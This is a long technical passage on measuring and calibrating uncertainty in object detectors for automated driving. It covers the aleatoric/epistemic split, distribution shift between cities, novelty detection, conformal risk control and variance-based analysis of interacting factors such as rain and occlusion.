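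The epistemic estimate did better. On ImageNet it followed the amount of data closely and barely responded to label noise, but with pretrained networks it was very small and followed label noise almost perfectly. A shared starting point probably made the networks too similar for their disagreement to show what they had not learned. This is a problem for driving detectors built on a foundation model, because an ensemble that shares one pretrained backbone may produce a low epistemic estimate for a scene unfamiliar to all its members.

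Correlation measures how consistently an uncertainty estimate rises and falls with the error rate, but not by how much. An estimate that changes only slightly can still have a correlation near 1. To compare how sensitive the estimates are, a tester would also need to know how many bits each one gained or lost, for example when the training data was halved.

De Jong and colleagues combine the four correlations into a single score by averaging their distances from the ideal values. A perfect split scores 0. Using total uncertainty for both estimates, with no split at all, scores 0.5 if its correlations are positive, because a stronger correlation with either change improves one estimate's score and worsens the other's by the same amount. Averaged over the four smaller datasets, the entropy formula scored between 0.36 and 0.46, depending on how the networks were sampled, which is slightly better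 than no split. A version of Kendall and Gal's variance split for class scores scored between 0.51 and 0.73, which is no better than no split.

*A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) studied the same question earlier. It also compared several ways of sampling networks, and found that ensembles were best at separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

### Unfamiliar inputs and correlated estimates

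*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested 19 methods, 12 of which allow the entropy split. On ImageNet, all 12 produced epistemic and aleatoric estimates with a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99. A rank correlation of 1 means that both estimates rank the images in the same order, so at 0.99 the split adds almost no information to total uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.91 for one of its models, so the problem also occurs with data other than photographs.

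De Jong and colleagues object that a high correlation between the two estimates doesn't prove that the split failed, because unclear images are often rare too. For example, a foggy night hides information and appears in few driving recordings, so both estimates should be high if they are accurate. They add that Mucsányi and colleagues started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, which may have made the split look worse.

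Mucsányi and colleagues tried to calculate how much correlation is unavoidable by comparing the networks' epistemic estimates with how much people disagreed about each image. They got at most 0.45, but the true figure could be higher because the accuracy of the epistemic estimates is in doubt. Pretraining can't fully explain the high correlations, because 11 of the 12 methods also had correlations of at least 0.93 on CIFAR-10, where de Jong and colleagues believe the networks were trained from scratch.

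Mucsányi and colleagues tested the prediction about unfamiliar inputs by mixing normal photographs with artificially corrupted ones and checking whether the uncertainty estimates were higher for the corrupted images. Measures based on disagreement between networks, which should suit this task according to the formula, were often not the best. Shallow Ensemble, which needs less computation than a full ensemble because its networks share most of their layers, did no better than a single ordinary network when the researchers used the epistemic part of its uncertainty estimate.

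The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, was the best detector of corrupted images. However, the researchers had tuned it on the same kind and severity of corruption, and it lost its lead when they increased the severity by one level. Corruption is also an imperfect test of unfamiliarity. Blur removes information as well as making an image unusual, so a higher estimate of aleatoric uncertainty would be correct. Sharp daylight images of unfamiliar road users, such as a person on crutches when the training data contain none, would better separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of lost information.

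Estimates of aleatoric uncertainty correlated only moderately with human disagreement about the images. Nearly all methods had rank correlations between 0.37 and 0.46, and none was clearly better than the rest.

### What remains useful

The best argument for separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty is that they call for different actions. De Jong and colleagues point out that a person or a better model may recognise an unfamiliar object in a clear image, but a hidden object requires a new picture. The distinction also matters when choosing which data to label. If every network's prediction for an object is ambiguous, the label may be only a guess, whereas if the networks make confident but conflicting predictions, a label settles the disagreement. Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), which Houlsby and colleagues proposed in 2011, therefore selects data by epistemic uncertainty.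 *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes BALD as effective at reducing uncertainty about the model.

BALD only has to rank images usefully, and a poor choice wastes only one label, so it can work with a much less accurate split of total uncertainty into its two parts than a safety analysis can. Its advantage over ranking by total uncertainty still shrinks as the correlation between the two parts grows, because the two methods then select nearly the same images.

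Methods that build the two estimates separately produce less correlated estimates. When Mucsányi and colleagues combined the Mahalanobis method with the ordinary network's own uncertainty, the rank correlation fell to 0.15. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports an epistemic estimate that tracks errors and an aleatoric estimate that tracks ambiguity in the input. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) cites a proof that the final class probabilities alone can't distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, since either kind can produce a score of 0.5. Its own method trains the aleatoric output against a separate measure of ambiguity.

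However, a low correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates does not show that the epistemic estimate is useful, because random numbers would also have a low correlation with an aleatoric estimate. In one series of tests with part of that method switched off, the two estimates had a correlation of about 0.2, but the correlation between the epistemic estimate and actual errors was below 0.03.

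The same caution applies to a result from pedestrian detection. In *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features*, Kumar, Poggi and colleagues (2025) calculated an aleatoric score from how unusual an object's features are overall, and an epistemic score from how well similar examples support them. A controller used both scores to switch between five sizes of YOLOv8 on videos of pedestrians, choosing larger networks mainly when the epistemic score was high. This reduced computation by 58 per cent compared with using the largest network alone, while a controller that used total uncertainty reduced it by 45 per cent.

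On these videos, the average epistemic score fell from 0.57 for the smallest YOLOv8 to 0.24 for the largest, while the aleatoric score stayed between 0.33 and 0.39. Kumar and colleagues calculated the epistemic score from three measures, which they weighted differently for each network, partly to lower the score's correlation with the aleatoric score. The fall may therefore not be due to capacity alone, though it matches the predicted effect. On a second dataset, of dancers, the aleatoric score also fell, from 0.31 to 0.18. The savings show that the epistemic score helped to allocate computation, but not that it measures missing knowledge, because it barely changed with the accuracy of the boxes.

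For a study of influence factors, the most defensible use of the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is to treat disagreement between independently trained networks as a sign of gaps in the data. The aleatoric part doesn't measure the effect of fog, a dirty lens or careless labelling, because it also changes with the amount of training data and probably with when training stops. To measure those effects, testers still have to vary the fog, the dirt on the lens and the quality of the labelling directly.

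Developers can check their own detector by repeating de Jong and colleagues' two experiments, retraining it on fractions of the data and with known shares of wrong labels. Passing this check would support conclusions about a dataset as a whole, but de Jong and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee a correct split of the uncertainty for a single image.

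## When operation differs from training

Suppose a company develops a detector in Boston and then sends its cars to Singapore. The cars encounter different buildings, trees and vehicles, drive on the left, and may carry a newer camera. The company can't count the detector's errors on the new images until someone labels them. Until then, it has to judge from the images and the detector's outputs whether the results measured in Boston still apply.

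### Four kinds of shift

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Driving example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs | The correct label for a given input | New buildings, trees and light |
| Prior probability shift | How common each class is | How each class looks | More cyclists and fewer pedestrians |
| Concept shift | The correct label for a given input | The inputs | One team labels vans as cars, another gives them their own class |
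| Changed hardware | The data that a scene produces | The scene | A camera with a wider view |

*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines the first three this way. A change in hardware is a form of covariate shift, but it can happen even if the car stays on the same streets.

A prior probability shift can make a detector's confidence wrong even if every object looks like those in the training data. Suppose a calibrated detector gives a distant figure a 0.8 probability of being a pedestrian and a 0.2 probability of being a cyclist. In a city where cyclists are four times as common relative to pedestrians as they were in training, the odds that the figure is a pedestrian fall from 4:1 to 1:1. The correct probability is then 0.5, but the detector still outputs 0.8.

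Using a different camera from the one used in training can cause position errors. If the focal length drops from 2,000 to 1,500 pixels, a pedestrian 50 metres away appears 51 pixels tall instead of 68. A detector that learned to judge distance from height with the old camera would place the pedestrian 67 metres away. *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (2026) isolates the effect of camera geometry by rendering identical driving scenes with different camera arrangements. Changing the geometry alone could change performance substantially, by an amount that depended strongly on the detector's architecture.

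*A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving* (2025) argues that recognising a shift matters more in practice than determining its kind. That is reasonable for a warning system, but the remedy depends on the kind of shift. New recordings help with unfamiliar streets, a concept shift requires new labels, and arithmetic can correct for a change in class frequencies if the new frequencies are known.

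### Why confidence can stay high

The last layer of a typical detector multiplies an object's features by learned weights, adds the results and converts the sum to a score for a class such as "pedestrian". The score reflects how far the features lie on the pedestrian side of a learned boundary and doesn't measure how close they are to the training data.

Suppose a detector computes a single feature v for each object and scores it as a pedestrian using 1/(1 + exp(−2v)). Pedestrians in the training data have values around 1.5 and score 0.95, while signposts have values around −1.5 and score 0.05. A kind of statue absent from the training data might have a value of 4. It would score 0.9997, higher than the real pedestrians, because it lies further from the decision boundary at v = 0.

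Long training may make this worse. Xie and colleagues plotted the features of their image classifier at two points in training. After 60 passes through the data, the classes formed separate clusters, with low-confidence images near the edges. After 200 passes, the clusters were tighter and almost no low-confidence images remained.

Temperature scaling doesn't solve the problem, because the correction learned in Boston stays the same in Singapore. It also can't help with missed objects, because they have no confidence score to correct. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which Oksuz and colleagues trained a version of Faster R-CNN on one driving dataset and tested it on another. The detector missed 58 per cent of the objects, but only 13 per cent of its detections were wrong. The cited figures include no result on data like the training data, so they don't show how much of the miss rate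 was due to the change of dataset.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A novelty detector compares each new input with the training data and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. Czarnecki and Salay suggest using an autoencoder, which measures this difference by reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the pixels of an image and those of its reconstruction. One weakness is that an image with little detail is easy to reconstruct, so a street in dense fog could get a low error even if the training data contain no fog.

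Feature distance compares the features inside a network instead of the pixels. Ignoring correlations between features, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

d² = Σᵢ (zᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ²

where zᵢ is a feature of the new input, and μᵢ and σᵢ are that feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data. A difference of 2 counts for more in a feature that hardly varies than in one that varies widely.

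Feature density estimates how common an object's features are in the training data. It can give a different result from distance when the data form several clusters. Suppose a feature has values around −3 for pedestrians by day and 3 for pedestrians at night, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. An object with a value of 0 is at the overall mean, so its distance is zero, but its density is about 45 times lower than at the centre of either cluster.

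*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites comparisons in which other methods detected changes in light and weather better than one type of autoencoder. It proposes taking the features from a large pretrained network so that the monitor doesn't depend on the detector's architecture.

None of these measures counts the detector's errors. A detector may find a pedestrian in an unfamiliar costume but miss one in a dark coat at dusk, even though its training data contain many examples of pedestrians in dark coats at dusk.

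### From alarms to the share of novel inputs

Czarnecki and Salay propose the frequency of novel inputs as the measure of uncertainty about the operational domain. The number of alarms is a poor estimate of it, because novelty detectors raise false alarms and miss some novel inputs. If s is the true share of novel inputs, D the share of them that raise an alarm, and F the share of familiar inputs that do so, the alarm rate is

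A = s · D + (1 − s) · F, so s = (A − F) / (D − F)

Suppose 6 per cent of inputs raise an alarm, and in tests the false alarm rate was 5 per cent and the detection rate 70 per cent. The estimated share of novel inputs is (0.06 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05), or about 1.5 per cent, which is about a quarter of the alarm rate. Fewer than one alarm in five comes from a novel input.

The estimated share of novel inputs is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. It is 3 per cent if the true rate is 4 per cent, and zero if the true rate is 6 per cent. Even with 10,000 independent inputs and exactly known rates, sampling error gives the estimate a margin of about 0.7 percentage points either way. Consecutive video frames are not independent, so their margin is usually wider.

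Machine-learning researchers call this correction adjusted counting. It assumes a prior probability shift, in which novel and familiar inputs each look the same on the road as they did in the tests and only their proportions change. This is doubtful for novelty, because developers can measure the detection rate only on the kinds of novelty they thought of. If the novelty detector recognises only 20 per cent of the novel inputs the cars meet, the same 6 per cent alarm rate implies that 6.7 per cent of inputs are novel.

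Developers can also compare whole periods or regions instead of single inputs. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) trains a classifier to tell two sets of driving scenarios apart. If the sets are equally large and don't differ, the classifier can do no better than 50 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy averaged 53.4 per cent for different weeks in the same region, which indicates a small shift. The shifts between regions were larger. According to the paper, a detectable shift need not change every performance measure equally.

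### Lowering confidence for unfamiliar objects

Beemelmanns and colleagues use feature density to adjust the detector's confidence instead of raising an alarm. They work with object queries, the lists of numbers that a transformer detector refines until each describes one possible object. Their camera and lidar detectors each have 900 queries of 256 numbers. Because each object has its own query, the method can treat a strange vehicle as unfamiliar even when the rest of the street is ordinary.

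One method of estimating a query's density runs the detector on the training scenes and keeps the queries that led to correct detections. For each class, it then fits a normalizing flow, a chain of reversible functions that reshapes the distribution of these queries into a normal distribution. The density of a new query is the density of its transformed version in the normal distribution, multiplied by how much the functions stretch the space around the query. For example, if a function doubles all distances along one feature, the density before the function is applied is twice the density after.

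The software expresses the new query's log-density as v, the number of standard deviations above or below the average on the calibration scenes. In the simplest version of the method, v changes the temperature, the divisor in temperature scaling:

T(v) = T · (1 + γ · tanh(s · v))

Beemelmanns and colleagues learn T and s from the calibration scenes. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1 and they set γ to 0.2 for class scores, density can change the temperature by at most 20 per cent. At a temperature of 1.5, a raw output of 2 gives a confidence of 0.79. For a very unfamiliar object, the temperature could rise to 1.8, which would lower the confidence to 0.75. The same change raises confidences below 0.5, for example from 0.34 to 0.37, even though unfamiliarity gives little reason to trust a doubtful detection more.

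Another version avoids this by combining the score and v into one number before fitting isotonic regression's rising curve. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested it on familiar nuScenes scenes and on artificially corrupted versions at three levels of severity. The table gives the calibration error of the class scores (D-ECE) in per cent.

| Correction | Camera, familiar | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, familiar | Lidar, corrupted |
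|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| One curve for all classes | 7.5 | 12.0 | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| One curve, with density | 7.2 | 10.8 | 5.2 | 10.0 |
| One curve per class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| One curve per class, with density | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

On corrupted camera images, using a separate curve for each class reduced the error by 5.6 points, and adding density reduced it by another 0.2. Beemelmanns and colleagues write that ordinary corrections end up close to the uncorrected detector under corruption, which is true of the camera detector with a single curve but not with a curve per class.

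Density helped more when the score also included position accuracy. With a separate curve for each class, density lowered the location-aware calibration error (LaECE) from 24.3 to 22.2 per cent for the camera detector and from 11.1 to 9.3 per cent for the lidar detector.

Including density in the correction lowered the average error but raised it under some corruptions. For the camera detector with a curve per class, D-ECE rose from 5.9 to 6.9 per cent in fog and from 6.3 to 6.7 per cent under motion blur. Most of the improvement came from dark images, where the error fell from 8.4 to 6.5 per cent. Averaged over the other four corruptions, the error was 7.2 per cent with the ordinary correction and 7.4 per cent with density. For the lidar detector, density raised the error in snow, fog and motion blur, and lowered it for the other three corruptions.

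The variances of the lidar boxes show a similar pattern. Adding density to a per-class correction reduced the average miscalibration of the box centre under corruption from 5.3 to 4.0 per cent. Under spatial misalignment, however, it raised miscalibration from 7.6 to 8.9 per cent, above the uncorrected detector's 8.2 per cent. A plausible reason is that misalignment moves objects without making them look unfamiliar.

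The best result for class scores came from a test in a different city. Beemelmanns and colleagues trained and calibrated the camera detector on the Boston scenes of nuScenes and tested it on the Singapore scenes. D-ECE was 10.1 per cent without correction, 5.1 per cent with a correction curve for each class, and 3.6 per cent when the curves also used density.

The training runs behind these results were not repeated, so a difference of 0.2 points may be due to chance. The method of estimating density also matters. When the researchers replaced the normalizing flow with a simpler mixture of normal distributions, the camera detector's average error under corruption was 7.43 per cent, practically the same as the 7.45 per cent without a density estimate. The flow took 9 milliseconds for 300 queries on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 0.6 milliseconds for the mixture.

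A more basic limitation is that the calibration scenes are all familiar, so the method assumes that the relationship between density and precision found among ordinary objects also holds for unusual ones. It also cannot recover a pedestrian the detector missed, because it only changes the confidence of existing boxes.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal risk control chooses a confidence threshold with a statistical guarantee. In the version Taylor and colleagues use, the developer sets a limit α on the share of objects missed per image, then takes the highest threshold τ for which

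n / (n + 1) · R(τ) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of calibration images and R(τ) is the average share of objects missed in them. With 100 images and a limit of 20 per cent, R(τ) can be at most 19.2 per cent. The small margin allows for the one new image the developer hasn't seen.

The guarantee limits the expected share of misses in a new image to α, regardless of the detector's architecture or how poorly it is calibrated. It holds on average over calibration sets and new images, not for each image or each kind of pedestrian, and it does not limit false alarms.

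It also requires exchangeability, which means that the new image could equally have been one of the calibration images. Weather and darkness break this condition because they persist from one image to the next. Suppose 90 per cent of the calibration images show day and 10 per cent night, and the detector misses 16.7 per cent of objects by day and 50 per cent at night. The average miss rate is 20 per cent, so the threshold meets a 20 per cent limit, but a car that sets out after dark misses half the objects for the whole journey.

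The guarantee weakens by at most the total variation distance between the calibration and operating distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under the two. If the distance is 0.1, a limit of 20 per cent rises to 30 per cent. The distributions of clear-day and foggy-night images hardly overlap, so the distance between them is close to 1 and the guarantee is useless. Developers also don't know the distance in practice.

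Developers who know how operating conditions differ from those in the calibration data can weight the calibration images to match. If a car drives half the time at night but only 10% of the calibration images were taken at night, each night image would count 5 times and each day image 0.56 times. With 1,000 images, the result would be about as precise as one from 360 unweighted images. According to *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), large weights may require larger calibration samples, and capping the weights generally introduces bias. Weighting cannot correct for night driving if the calibration data contain no night images.

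Taylor and colleagues set a separate threshold for each kind of weather, which doesn't require such weights. On DAWN, these thresholds kept the miss rate between 18.8 and 19.4 per cent in every condition. With a single threshold for all conditions, the miss rate in fog exceeded the 20 per cent limit in 98 per cent of 200 random splits of the data. Even at its lowest threshold, the detector missed between 11 and 18 per cent of the objects, so some limits can't be met however many false alarms are allowed.

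Taylor and colleagues also propose a rule that lets the developer choose λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. The software keeps a box when its estimated probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ), which is 9.1 per cent for λ = 10. In DAWN's fog images, 17 per cent of the boxes near this threshold were real, so the probabilities learned from BDD100K were too low there. A shift can therefore make estimates underconfident as well as overconfident. When they scored thresholds by the number of false alarms plus λ times the number of misses, separate thresholds for each weather condition were practically no better than a single one. They plan to add a conformal guarantee to the new rule but have not yet done so.

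### Moving an uncertainty threshold

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested how an uncertainty threshold chosen under one condition performs under another. They trained four lidar networks for each of two datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, and rejected car detections on which the networks disagreed too much or were not confident enough. They chose each threshold so that the share of accepted detections that were wrong stayed below a limit, then used it unchanged under other conditions.

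The table covers four changes from training conditions that broke a limit in at least some tests. The ranking score is the probability that a random wrong detection has a higher estimated uncertainty than a random correct one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The rain row uses low confidence as the uncertainty estimate, and the other rows use disagreement about the bounding box.

| Move | Ranking score | Wrong detections before rejection |
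|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.92 → 0.85 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 0.73 → 0.66 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 0.84 → 0.86 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.75 → 0.91 | 35% → 55% |

The uncertainty estimate became worse at ranking detections only when the distance increased. In rain, it ranked them as well as before, but more of them were wrong. With a threshold chosen to limit errors to 10 per cent of accepted detections, the average share of errors rose from 9 to 17 per cent in rain.

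In the move from nuScenes to KITTI, the ranking improved but the threshold failed more clearly. Disagreement was generally lower on KITTI, with a median of 0.12 for correct detections compared with 0.23 on nuScenes. As a result, the old threshold accepted about 25 per cent of the wrong detections instead of 8. A developer who checked only the ranking score would have missed this problem.

These results treat every frame as independent. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, only 5 of 240 comparisons were conclusive. Their test needs at least 368 independent recordings without an accepted error to confirm a limit of 1 per cent, by the reasoning behind the rule of three, but they had between 9 and 12 rainy recordings for each test. Even when frames were counted as independent, thresholds that met the 1 per cent limit after a move kept at most 29 per cent of the correct detections.

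### Why a move doesn't identify the cause

In *CityGen*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of a change of city. They trained one camera detector on nuScenes scenes from Boston and Singapore and another on scenes from Singapore alone. When tested in Boston, the first had a mean average precision of 16.5 per cent and the second 10.2 per cent. The drop was larger for a network that draws a map of the surroundings, whose score on a different measure fell from 76 to 43 per cent.

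The differences between the cities may not account for all of the 6.3 points the detector lost, because the Singapore detector also had less than half as much training data (12,435 samples instead of 28,130). In a related experiment, halving the Singapore data lowered the score by only 0.6 points, which suggests that quantity was the smaller cause. However, that experiment first trained the detector on computer-generated images, which may have reduced its need for real ones.

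Patel and Jung's move from nuScenes to KITTI changed even more at once: the lidar, the country, the mix of objects and the trained networks. The labels also changed, because KITTI treats vans as a separate class. Patel and Jung excluded 2,454 KITTI detections that lay on vans or in unlabelled areas, because counting them as errors might have been unfair. Their comparison of clear weather with rain doesn't isolate the effect of rain either, because the rainy scenes came from different places with different traffic.

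A detector may also score lower in a new place because objects there are harder to detect. Suppose a detector trained in city A scores 60 per cent there and 50 per cent in city B, while one trained on the same amount of data from B scores 52 per cent in B. Eight of the ten points lost would then reflect the greater difficulty of B, and two the lack of local training data. Without the second detector, a tester would wrongly attribute all ten points to the lack of local training data.

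To find which property of B causes that two-point loss, researchers must change one property at a time. Qian and colleagues came close with a generator that redraws Singapore's street layouts in the visual style of Boston. Training the Singapore detector on these images before the real ones raised its score in Boston from 10.2 to 13.1 per cent. When the generator used descriptions of Singapore's style instead, the score was 11.2 per cent, so about 1.9 points of the gain came from Boston's appearance and the rest from the additional images and training. The generator doesn't change road layouts or vehicle positions, so the experiment can't measure how much these contribute to the remaining gap.

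## Separating the contributions of factors that act together

A pedestrian may be standing in heavy rain, half hidden by a parked car. If the detector misses her, the cause could be the rain, the car or the combination of the two. Testers can't just add up effects they measured one at a time, as the study of dirt and windscreen distortion showed. These invented miss rates illustrate the problem.

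| Weather | Unoccluded | Occluded |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 5% | 20% |
| Rain | 10% | 40% |

### Interaction depends on the scale

The detector misses 5 per cent of pedestrians when there is neither rain nor occlusion. Rain alone adds 5 percentage points to the miss rate, and occlusion alone adds 15. If the effects added up, the detector would miss 25 per cent of pedestrians under both. It misses 40 per cent, so the interaction between rain and occlusion adds another 15 points.

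The same miss rates show no interaction when compared as ratios. Rain doubles the miss rate with or without occlusion, and occlusion quadruples it whether or not it is raining. Together they multiply it by 2 × 4 = 8, from 5 to 40 per cent.

Another way to predict the joint effect is to assume that rain and occlusion cause misses independently. In rain, the detector finds 90 of every 95 pedestrians it would otherwise have found, and with occlusion it finds 80 of every 95. Applying both reductions to the original detection rate of 95 per cent gives 75.8 per cent, or a miss rate of 24.2 per cent, far below the actual 40 per cent.

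A claim that two factors interact therefore means little unless the scale is given. Percentage points are better for counting missed people, since the extra 15 points mean 150 more missed pedestrians in every thousand who are both occluded and in rain. Ratios are convenient for predicting the effect of an untested combination, but only if there is evidence that the factors' effects multiply.

### Changing one factor or several

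A tester who changes one factor at a time measures dry and unoccluded conditions, rain alone, and occlusion alone, but never measures the 40 per cent for rain and occlusion together. A factorial experiment tests every combination of the chosen levels, so it measures the interaction directly. The tutorial *From design of experiments to analysis of variance of multivariate data* (2026) describes factorial experiments as the best design for estimating interactions.

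Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, compare the two designs. Their framework supported the approval of a BMW system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams. In their example, engineers want to know what affects the distance at which a sensor detects a vehicle that is partly blocking the lane. The four candidate factors are the vehicle's sideways offset, its orientation, the car's own speed and rain. The data are invented, and come from this formula:

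y = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + noise

Each x is −1 at the factor's low level and +1 at its high level. Orientation is x₂ and speed is x₃. Rain, x₄, is not in the formula because it has no effect.

The one-at-a-time design, with 20 runs for each of 5 combinations of factor levels, showed no significant effect of orientation because it varied orientation only at low speed, where orientation's main effect and its interaction with speed cancel out. At high speed, changing orientation from its low to its high level lowers the response y by 8. The factorial design, with 6 runs for each of 16 combinations, detected both the main effect and the interaction.

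The factorial design also gave confidence intervals about a third narrower than the other design's, with 96 runs instead of 100. It used all 96 runs to estimate each factor's effect, whereas the other design compared only 40 runs per factor.

The number of combinations doubles with each added two-level factor, and some combinations are impossible, such as rain in a tunnel. Werling and colleagues therefore also recommend designs that test only some of the combinations. These designs rely on the observation that a few factors and simple interactions usually account for most of the variation in a system.

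Leaving out combinations of factors can make an interaction look like the effect of another factor. Suppose a tester adds darkness to the rain example but tests only four of the eight combinations. Scenes are dark when rain and occlusion are both present or both absent, and light otherwise. If darkness has no effect, the dark scenes have miss rates of 5 and 40 per cent, averaging 22.5, and the light scenes have miss rates of 10 and 20 per cent, averaging 15. The tester would wrongly conclude that darkness adds 7.5 percentage points to the miss rate.

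Estimating an interaction also takes a lot of data, because the estimate combines the sampling errors of four miss rates. With 100 independent pedestrians in each cell, the 15-point interaction has a margin of error of about 14 points. With 400 in each cell, the margin is about 7 points.

Simulation can reduce this error by rendering the same pedestrians under every combination, so that differences between pedestrians largely cancel out. The virtual streets of ProcSy would allow this. Engineers can't repeat a scene as exactly on a test track, but Werling and colleagues advise recording all the sensor data so that engineers can replay the experiment through each new version of the software without driving it again.

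### The measurement guide's formula

JCGM's guide combines the uncertainties of several inputs without testing every combination. If a result y is a function f of inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, its combined standard uncertainty u_c(y) follows from

u_c²(y) = Σᵢ cᵢ² u²(xᵢ) + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ cᵢ cⱼ u(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here u(xᵢ) is the standard uncertainty of an input, and the sensitivity coefficient cᵢ is the derivative of f with respect to that input. The covariance u(xᵢ, xⱼ) measures how much two inputs vary together. If the inputs are independent, their covariances are zero, and so is the second sum.

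The formula works well for simple physical calculations. In the pinhole example, the pedestrian's height of 68 pixels in the image puts her 50 metres away. A standard uncertainty of 0.1 metres in her real height contributes 2.9 metres to the uncertainty in her distance, and a standard uncertainty of 1 pixel in her image height contributes 0.7 metres. The combined uncertainty is √(2.9² + 0.7²), or about 3 metres, nearly all of it from the uncertainty in her real height.

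For the rain example, a tester can code each factor as 0 when absent and 1 when present. A factor present in a share p of scenes then has a variance of p(1 − p). If rain occurs in 10 per cent of scenes and occlusion in 30 per cent, independently, the variances are 0.09 and 0.21. With the effects measured in dry, unoccluded scenes, the formula gives

5² × 0.09 + 15² × 0.21 = 49.5

in squared percentage points. The true variance of the miss rate across scenes is 69.5. Using average effects brings the result closer. Rain adds 5 points for the 70 per cent of pedestrians who are unoccluded and 20 points for the rest, an average of 9.5. The average effect of occlusion is 16.5 points. With these values the formula gives 65.3, and the missing 4.3 comes from the interaction.

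Suppose occlusion is more common in rain, perhaps because of umbrellas, and affects half of rainy scenes but still 30 per cent of scenes overall. The covariance is then 0.02, and the covariance term adds 2 × 9.5 × 16.5 × 0.02 = 6.3 to the variance. That part of the variance comes from rain and occlusion jointly, so assigning it to either one is arbitrary.

Several features of a neural network violate the formula's assumptions:

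- **Curvature and jumps.** The formula replaces the function with a straight line near one point. A detector's output can jump, for example when slightly heavier rain lowers a score from 0.31 to 0.29 and the threshold is 0.30. Miss rates over many pedestrians change more smoothly, but they can still curve. The guide calls for higher-order terms when curvature matters, and here such a term would supply exactly the missing 4.3.
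- **Factors without a numerical scale.** A city or an object class has no standard deviation.
- **Incomplete inputs.** The network receives pixels or lidar points, not a rain level and an occlusion level. Two pedestrians with the same values for both can still get different results.

Werling and colleagues similarly warn that multiplying a sensitivity by an input's spread assumes the model is roughly linear, and they say this assumption does not hold for most of their hazard scenarios.

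### Shares of variance

Variance-based sensitivity analysis doesn't assume a straight line. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) describes the usual method, which divides the variance of an output into parts due to single factors and parts due to their interactions. Dividing each part by the total gives its Sobol index. For the rain example, with independent factors, the parts are:

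| Source | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 9.5² × 0.09 | 8.1 | 12% |
| Occlusion | 16.5² × 0.21 | 57.2 | 82% |
| Interaction | 15² × 0.09 × 0.21 | 4.3 | 6% |

A factor's total index includes every interaction it takes part in, as *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (2025) explains. The total indices here are 18 per cent for rain and 88 per cent for occlusion. They add up to more than 100 per cent because both include the interaction between rain and occlusion.

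These shares depend on both the detector and the place. In a city where it rains in 30 per cent of scenes, the same detector's shares would be about 17 per cent for rain, 73 per cent for occlusion and 9 per cent for the interaction.

The shares also refer only to differences between the average miss rates of the four kinds of scene. Whether a single pedestrian is detected or missed varies much more. With an overall miss rate of 10.45 per cent, the variance of that outcome is 936 squared percentage points. Rain and occlusion together explain about 7 per cent of this variance, and the 82 per cent for occlusion is a share of that 7 per cent.

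A developer can calculate directly how much removing each factor would reduce misses. Without rain, the overall miss rate would fall from 10.45 to 9.5 per cent, and without occlusion to 5.5 per cent. These reductions, 0.95 and 4.95 percentage points, add up to more than the 5.45 points that removing both would achieve, because removing either factor also removes the interaction, so the sum counts it twice.

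Calculating the shares for many factors requires evaluating the model many times. *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels* (2019) distinguishes two approaches: sampling the original model many times, or fitting a simpler model to a limited number of its results and calculating the shares from that. *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos* (2025) takes the second approach. Its simpler model is a sum of polynomials whose coefficients give the Sobol indices, including those for interactions. The paper applies this method to image classifiers, so it doesn't address matching predicted boxes to objects or accounting for missed objects, as object detection requires.

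### Dividing the effect in one scene

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the combined effect of the factors in a particular scene among those factors. Each factor's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across every possible order of introducing the factors.

In a scene with rain and occlusion, the miss rate is 35 points higher than in a dry, unoccluded one. Rain adds 5 points to the miss rate of the dry, unoccluded scene and 20 points if occlusion is already present, an average of 12.5. Occlusion adds 15 points without rain and 30 with it, an average of 22.5. The two averages add up to the full 35 points, and each includes half of the 15-point interaction, which is the increase that occurs only when both factors are present.

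Dividing the extra 15 points equally is a convention, since the data don't show how much of them to assign to each factor. On a ratio scale, the doubling from rain counts as one doubling and the quadrupling from occlusion as two, which would assign 11.7 points to rain and 23.3 to occlusion.

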